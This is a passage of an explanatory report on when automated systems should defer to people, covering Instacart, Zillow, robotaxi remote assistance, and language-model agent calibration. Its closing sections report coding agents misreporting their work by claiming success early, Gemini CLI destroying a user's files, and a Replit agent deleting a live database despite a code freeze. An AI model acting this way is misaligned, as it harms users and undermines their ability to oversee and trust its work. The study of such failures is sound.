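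Starting in mid-March 2020, a measure of the accuracy of Instacart's model fell from 93% to 61%, which alerted the company's engineers (Vanian, 2020, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*). Customers who had bought toilet paper only occasionally were stockpiling it, along with wipes, eggs and cheese.

Vanian says the measure evaluates how many items shoppers find, so part of the drop could reflect emptier shelves. Instacart later said that the gap between predicted and actual availability had widened, which is more direct evidence of model error. Cancellations caused by missing items also spiked.

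Instacart's engineers could learn whether predictions were right sooner than the cancer researchers could, because shoppers marked each item "found" or "not found" as they worked. The engineers began training the model on no more than ten days of this data instead of several weeks, and updated its estimates every hour instead of every three hours. Recent data described the new conditions better, but there was less of it to learn from.

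By June, the measure had recovered to about 85%. Conditions were still changing, as protests after the murder of George Floyd affected which stores were open and how well they were stocked.

Instacart also developed adjustable thresholds for deciding which items to offer. A higher threshold hides more items that may be missing, but also hides some that are on the shelf. Staff could change the threshold for a particular retailer, place or type of product while the model adapted. This is useful when low-scoring items are still the most likely to be missing. It would help less with toilet paper that still scored 95%, because a threshold high enough to hide it would also hide most of the shop's other items.

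### What banks told the Bank of England

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks, which together held around 88% of UK bank assets, about how the pandemic had affected their machine learning. Around 35%, or about nine banks, reported that their models had performed worse, according to the Bank's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021).

Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, thought the likely causes included rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers delay payments. Forbearance could make a missed payment a less reliable sign of financial trouble. Banks had to recalibrate their traditional models as well as their machine learning models.

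This is weaker evidence than the hospital studies. The banks assessed themselves about five months into the pandemic, and the survey had no questions about what measures they had used or how soon they had noticed. It distinguished only between small and large effects. A bank that had not checked its models would have had no decline to report, so the true share could be higher. But the nine banks that reported a problem did not necessarily make costly decisions because of it.

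The Bank called for more continuous monitoring instead of occasional tests. Bholat and colleagues also warned that banks may find it harder to monitor models bought from suppliers, because they know less about how the supplier built them. If many banks used the same model, they could all make the same mistake at once.

### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow runs property websites and is known for its automatic estimates of home values. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold homes. On 2 November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It also expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

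On a call with investors that day, Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business had depended on forecasting home prices three to six months ahead. The company had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on its homes, but it went from a gain of 5.76% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton said the forecasts had been wrong in both directions, by more than Zillow had thought possible.

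Allen Parker, Zillow's finance chief, said that early in 2021 the forecasts had not kept up with fast-rising prices, and managers had decided to buy homes more quickly. He said prices rose much more slowly later in the year, so Zillow had agreed to pay more for homes than it could expect to recover.

Investors who sued Zillow put more of the blame on managers. Their complaint, published by the law firm KTMC (2026), alleges that managers thought the model was undervaluing homes and causing Zillow to miss its buying targets. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarises the allegation that managers then added up to 7% to the algorithm's prices under a programme called Project Ketchup. Purchases more than doubled in one quarter, and Zillow told investors that better pricing models and strong demand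 were responsible.

The court has not ruled on whether these allegations are true. Its order only allowed the investors to sue as a group, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial will begin in September 2027.

The two explanations are compatible. In the invented example below, a model always forecasts a 4% price rise over four months, and managers add 3 percentage points to correct for its low offers in the spring.

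| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Actual price rise over four months | 6% | 2% |
| Model's forecast | 4% | 4% |
| Error in the model's forecast | 2 points too low | 2 points too high |
| Error after the managers' increase | 1 point too high | 5 points too high |

The managers' correction makes the spring forecast more accurate but the autumn forecast less accurate, because the model's error has changed direction by then.

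The alleged increases could account for much of the loss, but the figures are too rough to settle the matter. According to the investors, Zillow admitted to overpaying for nearly 18,000 homes and expected to lose up to $569 million on them, or about $32,000 each. It was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. An extra 7% on a $400,000 home is $28,000, but 7% was the most that managers allegedly added, and the average increase could have been much smaller.

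Sellers' choices may also have increased Zillow's losses. Only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it. Owners were more likely to accept when Zillow had overvalued their home, so Zillow would tend to buy the homes it had overvalued most, even if its offers were accurate on average.

Zillow's managers detected the first error because they were buying too few homes. The second took longer to find because the best evidence was the price Zillow got when it resold a home months later. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. Renovation delays, which the investors partly blamed on Zillow's cuts to contractors' pay, slowed sales and so delayed that evidence.

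Zillow's first public explanation, on 18 October, was a backlog of renovations and a shortage of workers. On 31 October analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets reported that the company had listed many homes for less than it had paid. Zillow announced the closure two days later.

Barton said Zillow could have blamed extraordinary events, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would have been naive to assume such events would not happen again. Instacart could retrain its model and tolerate some missing groceries, whereas Zillow had to risk large sums on each set of forecasts before learning whether they were right. To separate the model's share of the loss from the managers', an analyst would need the algorithm's original price for each home, the amount managers added and the resale price.

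## Driverless cars that ask remote staff for help, 2023 to 2026

The software in a driverless taxi can stop the car and ask a remote worker for help. Between 2023 and 2026, this arrangement failed in several American cities. In San Francisco and Phoenix, software misread a situation and acted on the mistake. In Austin, Texas, a car stopped for a school bus and asked a sensible question, but a remote worker gave the wrong answer. During a power cut in San Francisco, so many cars asked for help at about the same time that the staff fell behind.

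### What the remote worker does

The taxis in these cases have Level 4 automation, which means their software does all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions. If something fails, the software must bring the car to a safe stop by itself, whereas in a Level 3 car the driver must take over. The remote worker only gives advice, and the software still steers and brakes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that engineers generally program driverless cars to stop and ask for remote assistance when the software is unsure. Whether this is safe depends on where the car stops. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should arguably count as Level 3. He wants the industry's standards to set a minimum for what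 qualifies as a safe stop.

None of this helps if the software doesn't register any doubt.

### Cruise: a car that moved with a woman beneath it

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She was seriously injured.

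Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident (Carrier Management, 2024). The car detected the Nissan hitting the woman, and slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her too. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes this as aggressive braking. Both accounts can be true, because even hard braking slows a car only slightly in a fraction of a second.

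After the woman fell, the lidar no longer detected most of her body, only her legs. The car ran over her with its left wheel before stopping. It could then have stayed where it was.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It often pulled the car over out of traffic, but sometimes kept it stationary. This time it misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact and ordered the car to pull over. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision with another vehicle, since a car stopped in traffic is a hazard, but moving the car is dangerous when someone is under it.

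The software also had the car's location wrong, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car was already in the lane next to the curb, which made the manoeuvre pointless. The car moved at 7.7 mph.

Remote staff became aware of the crash. The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didnt think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was* quotes an interviewer's notes in which one remote operator recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Neither is known to have tried to stop it. At 7.7 mph a car covers 20 feet in less than two seconds, so even with the time it took to speed up and stop, they would have had only a few seconds to intervene. The software had detected the collision and responded by pulling over, without waiting for a person to approve.

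Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate, a fleet with Cruise's fault would have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Staff intended to rely on a video of the accident to show the dragging, so they didn't point it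 out, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise later cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman (2024).

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. It stayed there while a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, called 911, and moved to the curb only when the worker directed it to, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

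### Two cars, one towed pickup

In December 2023, two Waymo taxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup, which was facing backwards behind a tow truck. The taxis had wrongly predicted what other traffic would do, and Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck.

Vehicles usually travel in the direction they face, and software trained on ordinary traffic would probably learn to predict this. A towed pickup follows the tow truck whichever way the pickup is facing. The pickup was large and visible, and a system confident in its prediction of where it would go would not stop to request help.

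When one car misjudges an odd sight, others running the same software are likely to repeat the mistake, as the second taxi did within minutes. After a human driver's mistake, the next driver may well get it right. Shared software also makes a fix easier to distribute. Waymo began sending one out nine days after the collisions. It later issued its first recall, which potentially involved 444 vehicles, according to Newsday.

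### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. These signals include flashing red lights and stop arms, which swing out from the side of the bus.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta, Georgia, came from a side street on the right of a school bus and stopped for it. The car then crossed in front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report. The agency considered earlier similar incidents very likely, given how many miles Waymo's cars were driving.

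Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation of why its cars sometimes failed to stay stopped for school buses. Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, the software sometimes concluded that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

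This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem, which began with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. School buses are common on American roads, so the novelty was in the software.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. The company installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The recall report does not mention remote staff, and the fault it describes could occur without human error.

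### The answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

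Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the second westbound lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt that read "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before anyone answered, a fourth vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. An agent in Novi replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five with human drivers.

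The software had done much of what designers hope for. It stopped the car, identified the fact that mattered most and asked the remote agent a question about it, to which the correct answer was "Yes". Because the car was stationary, the agent was not limited to the few seconds that the Tempe operator had in 2018 or the minute that the Patriot crew had in 2003.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered incorrectly. Its preliminary account doesn't cover what the agent could see, how clear the video was or how long the agent took to reply. The passing traffic might have made it look as though the bus was not signalling, but that is speculation. Shepardson writes in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB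 Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) also overstates the agency's findings, since it has not yet determined a probable cause.

Even careful agents sometimes make mistakes, and a small error rate can lead to many errors across a large fleet. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If 1,000 of these encounters led to a question, and agents wrongly answered "No" once in 500 times, two cars a week would drive past a bus that was picking up or dropping off children.

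A wrong "No" from an agent is also more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because the car may drive past children in the road rather than wait a little longer than it needs to. Waymo could therefore require a second agent to agree before a car passes what might be a signalling bus, though this would help less if both agents were watching the same unclear video. Or the software could keep the car stationary while its sensors detected a stop arm, whatever the agent said. That would have worked in Austin only if the sensors had detected the stop arms, which the NTSB's account does not establish.

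### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars in the autumn of 2025. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that software updates were in place, according to a district letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one case, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

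Those five violations may not all be evidence against the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may still have been running the old software. But Waymo had received at least four more violations since the update by the time the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

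Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Waymo traced its fault to a release from August, so any of the nine that happened before then must have had another cause.

The incident on 12 January also suggests more than one cause. Waymo's fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for a bus, but the recall report describes no change to how remote agents answer questions. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. It also requested video of any remote assistance in the incidents.

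The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school, but the company refused. Waymo has since run tests with Austin's buses to learn more about the lighting patterns on their stop arms.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. The NTSB's investigation also remains open.

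### Waymo's safety argument

In its defense, Waymo says its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. None of the school bus incidents led to a collision, and Waymo says the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while its cars drove past the buses. The company told CBS News it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin.

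The pedestrian figure is relevant because a city might reasonably accept some new kinds of mistake in return for far fewer injuries. But it covers all driving, so it does not show how the cars behave around buses. Working sensors do not remove the danger either, because a school bus can hide a child from them. In Santa Monica, Waymo says, its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her.

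In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman disputes the comparison with human drivers. He roughly calculates that Waymo's record of school bus violations is much worse than theirs, perhaps ten times worse.

The raw counts can't settle this because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars. Suppose human drivers committed 5,000 violations in Austin in the months when Waymo's cars committed 24. The table compares two invented values for Waymo's share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

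| Waymo's share of encounters | Violations if its cars matched human drivers | Actual violations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 5 | 24 | Nearly 5 times worse |
| 1 in 100 | about 50 | 24 | About twice as good |

NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Analysts could use that number and a similar estimate for human drivers to compare the two fairly.

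Koopman's second argument is that if the violations were new in autumn 2025, Waymo's earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. This argument does not depend on the rate, and Waymo's recall report supports it by dating the fault to the August release. The company's cars had passed 100 million miles the month before.

He also points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses have cameras that record violations automatically, whereas Atlanta relied on people noticing them. Waymo's own monitoring found one early incident, in September, but cities without such cameras may have had violations that nobody recorded.

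### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped in the road.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car would first ask a remote worker to confirm that its choice was safe. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time a sudden spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

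City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. That is about one stoppage for every four or five dark traffic signals the cars crossed, although some cars may have been stuck in traffic away from those signals. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, so that figure more likely counts stoppages, including repeat stops by the same car.

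Workers had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's emergency crews moved at least two themselves. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's telephone line for emergency crews was slow, and the city once waited almost an hour for a response.

Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested that the power cut might have disrupted wireless communication, that the cars might have rejected every suggestion the staff made, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account of a backlog best fits the last explanation, but it does not rule out communication problems, and Axios reported that the outage had also affected cellular networks. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an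 "operational management failure".

### How many agents a fleet needs

The number of agents a company needs depends on how often its cars ask for help. If N cars each ask once every T seconds, and an answer takes s seconds, the average number of agents busy at any moment is

N × s / T

Take an invented fleet of 1,000 cars and an answer time of 30 seconds.

| Each car asks | Questions per minute | Agents busy |
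|---|---|---|
| Every 2 hours | 8 | about 4 |
| Every 50 minutes | 20 | 10 |
| Every 5 minutes | 200 | 100 |

On a normal day, four agents would be busy on average. Questions arrive irregularly, so a cautious company might put ten on duty. Ten would still be far too few if every car started asking for help after every five minutes of driving.

Ten agents can answer 20 questions a minute, so they would need 50 minutes to answer all 1,000 cars once. After each answer, a car would drive for five minutes and then wait 45 minutes for the next one. Once the backlog had built up, about 900 cars would be stationary at any moment. Any that stopped in traffic lanes would also block one another, as happened in San Francisco.

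If agents took 15 seconds to answer instead of 30, each car would still wait about 20 minutes, and about 800 cars would be stationary. The same ten agents could just about keep up if the cars sent a tenth as many questions.

Planning remote staffing for an average day fails because a single event can make many cars ask for help at once. When a strange object confuses one car in a fleet of 1,000, the others are usually driving normally, but a power cut confuses many of them at the same time.

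Nobody outside Waymo can repeat this calculation with real numbers. At a hearing in March 2026, the company declined to tell the city how many remote workers it had per car or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

### Fewer questions and better stops

Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions its cars ask. It said it would give them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This seems sensible, because an outage would explain why a traffic light is dark. Waymo also told the city it was creating a system to decide which problems to deal with first. Smith had recommended something similar, noting that staff might need to free certain cars before others could move.

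When cars ask fewer questions, people also check fewer of their decisions. This could let more mistakes through if agents often caught them, but if agents almost always approved the car's plan, the checks caused delay for little benefit. Waymo's account of the outage omits how many of the 7,000 crossings involved a check and how many checks led to a different decision.

The company also has to decide what a car should do while it waits. Stopping in the lane was right for the Waymo car in Santa Monica and would have been right for the Cruise car, but in the power cut stopping there obstructed fire crews. A car may also fail to stop when it should. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road, even though the water could be too deep to drive through.

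A remote worker can help choose between these responses only while the connection works. An earthquake could damage the phone network as well as the traffic lights, and cars waiting in the road for an answer would then block emergency crews until someone moved them. To avoid that, a car would need to get out of traffic without help, after first confirming that nobody was underneath it.

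## Language-model agents that decide when to ask, 2023 to 2026

A driverless taxi that stops to ask for help can block a road, but a software agent can usually wait for an answer without obstructing anyone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In a language-model agent, a neural network trained to predict text chooses each action. A program carries out the action, adds the result to the text, and runs the network again to choose the next one.

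Most of the evidence on when agents ask for help comes from programming. Automatic tests can check whether an agent's code works, so researchers can compare its predicted success with its actual success.

### Three sources of confidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can use the probability of its chosen answer to a multiple-choice question as a confidence score. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did this with practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. At a similar probability, only 55% of the answers from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right.

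These are softmax scores, which can be high on unfamiliar input. They are also hard to use for longer answers, because the probability is split between phrasings that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris".

A second method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This can be used for any task, but the model generates the percentage the same way it generates other text, so it may not match the model's success rate.

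A third way to estimate confidence is to run the same question several times and count how many answers agree in meaning. If seven out of ten answers name the same city, the confidence is 0.7. Like an ensemble, this method fails when every attempt repeats the same mistake. It is also awkward for agents, because an agent cannot delete the same file ten times to compare the results and would have to run its attempts on a copy.

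### How further training affects calibration

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The average score on multiple-choice exam questions rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%, but calibration got worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's work for the finding that such training harms calibration even when accuracy improves.

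*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a model trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but that dividing its raw scores by 2.5 before the softmax step largely fixed the problem. If there are two possible answers and their raw scores differ by 5, the higher-scoring answer gets a confidence of 0.993. The division reduces the difference to 2 and the confidence to 0.881. The researchers warned that more intensive training might cause distortions this method could not correct.

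Calibration also depends on how a model is trained. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration over the meanings of answers and found that base models, even small ones, were well calibrated. In one family of models, a version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on people's preferences between answers did not. Reasoning step by step before answering could also harm calibration.

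Benchmark scoring may be part of the cause. Most benchmarks give zero points for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than declining to answer. If benchmarks deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average −0.8 points, and declining would score better.

### Why a long task is different

An agent can be well calibrated on every step and still often fail the task. If a task has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 98% chance of success, the chance of completing the task is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

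| Steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

If the agent asks for help only when its confidence in the next step falls below 90%, it will never ask, even on the 100-step task. To have a 90% chance of finishing 20 steps, it must complete each one about 99.5% of the time.

In a real task, the success of each step depends on earlier steps. An agent that runs tests may find and correct an early mistake, which raises its chances of success, but a mistake it does not notice can spoil every later step. A useful estimate of those chances therefore has to cover the whole task, including the agent's ability to recover.

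### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested estimates of an agent's chance of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change existing software. The tasks involved an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. A second agent, running on the same model, gave one estimate before the work began and another after reviewing the finished code. In another version of the review, it was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

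The table's "before" and "bug search" columns add the study's published overconfidence figures to the actual success rates.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after review | Predicted after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates were too high and also poor at separating good work from bad. After an ordinary review, their AUC was between 0.51 and 0.58, little better than guessing. A company that sent every change with an estimate below 70% to a person would have missed 72% of the failures. The bug search reduced that to 45%.

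In one task, the agent had to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier, and its one-line change failed. The ordinary reviewer had found the change plausible and given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs had given it 25% after noticing that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out.

For GPT, the bug search lowered the estimates for good and bad work by about the same amount. That improves calibration but does not help anyone choose which changes to check. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for bad work, but there were so few tasks that the difference could be due to chance.

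Agreement between models was also a poor guide to accuracy. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Doubt during a task

An agent that recognises partway through that its attempt is failing could ask for help before doing more damage. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic for this ability. They used 499 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and asked each model to re-estimate its chance of success after every action.

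All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their estimates of success rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, so the estimates distinguished the two groups better early than late. Most of the OpenAI models got better at telling the groups apart as they worked. Models that could reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

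Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell instead, from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But the estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within about 5 percentage points of each other. An agent that asked for help whenever its estimate dropped would have interrupted attempts that were going to succeed about as often as those that were going to fail. The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so their opposite trends do not necessarily conflict.

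Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure, and chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of completing each one. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The models' choices were mostly sensible given their own estimates. A model that puts its chance of success at 80% should accept a contract, because it expects to gain 60 cents, but if the true chance is 50%, it will gain nothing on average.

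Neither study varied how familiar the tools or software were, so the results cannot separate the effects of novelty from those of difficulty. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey of how agents cope with new situations, notes that an agent can judge its uncertainty by observing its surroundings. For example, it can check whether a file exists before relying on it.

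### How often agents ask in practice

Anthropic studied its programming agent, Claude Code, in a sample of 500,000 sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Cosmic, a software vendor, the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.

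Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautioned that it might be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Many stops had little to do with the model doubting it was right. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping, and the most common, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice of approaches. Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were to get missing passwords or other access.

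Independent data shows far fewer questions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts.

The two datasets cover different people and projects, and the researchers may have counted questions differently. Neither dataset shows how often the agent should have asked. An agent that asked in 3% of turns could have asked whenever it should have, although the number of corrections makes that unlikely.

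By default, Claude Code also needs the user's approval for each action, whether or not the agent has doubts. But Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that many were still watching.

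*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to a coding agent's behavior. The episodes came from 20,574 sessions with various agents, including sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat. In 11% of the episodes, the agent had acted before gathering enough information about the project. In 23%, it had misreported its own work, often by claiming success too early.

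Agents rarely corrected themselves. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91% were resolved only after the developer objected, and in 3% the agent fixed the problem on its own. Agents fixed their own mistakes more often, about 20% of the time, when the problem was a badly formed command, probably because the computer returns an error message. The study counted only problems that developers complained about, so it missed mistakes that agents fixed before anyone objected and mistakes nobody noticed.

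Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of the harm was wasted effort and lost trust, but Tang and colleagues point out that the harm stayed limited because developers were watching closely.

Another approach gives the decision to a separate model. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a "sentinel" that monitors a programming agent and decides when the agent should stop for help. Clear examples of such moments are rare in ordinary logs, so the researchers took more from SWE-chat sessions in which an agent had asked a necessary question. They hid the question and its answer, so the sentinel had to infer the need for help from what came before. Because these added examples all come from agents that did ask, the sentinel may learn less from them about cases where agents carry on without noticing a problem.

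### Gemini CLI: moving files to a missing folder

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files while using Gemini CLI, Google's command-line programming agent. He had asked it to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent recognised that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and suggested creating the new subfolder first. The command to create it failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, according to an account reposted by the AI Incident Database.

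The agent then ran a series of commands to move the files into the missing folder. AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* reports that these commands overwrote all but one of the files. On some systems, moving a file to a folder that does not exist gives the file the folder's name instead, so each file moved this way replaces the one before it.

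This resembles the 20-step example, except that the steps were not independent. Each move would have been harmless if the folder had existed, so one wrong belief made them all destructive. The agent could have checked by listing the folder's contents before moving anything. A rule requiring approval for irreversible actions might not have helped, because moving a file is normally easy to undo.

The account comes from Gupta, who published what he described as the full record of the session. The record includes no confidence score. The agent later called its mistake an "unacceptable, irreversible failure". But a language model generates such a statement from the conversation so far, including the user's complaints, so it is not evidence of how confident the model was when it moved the files.

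### Replit: a wrong answer about recovery

The same month, an agent from the programming service Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, 2025). Lemkin said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database*, 2025).

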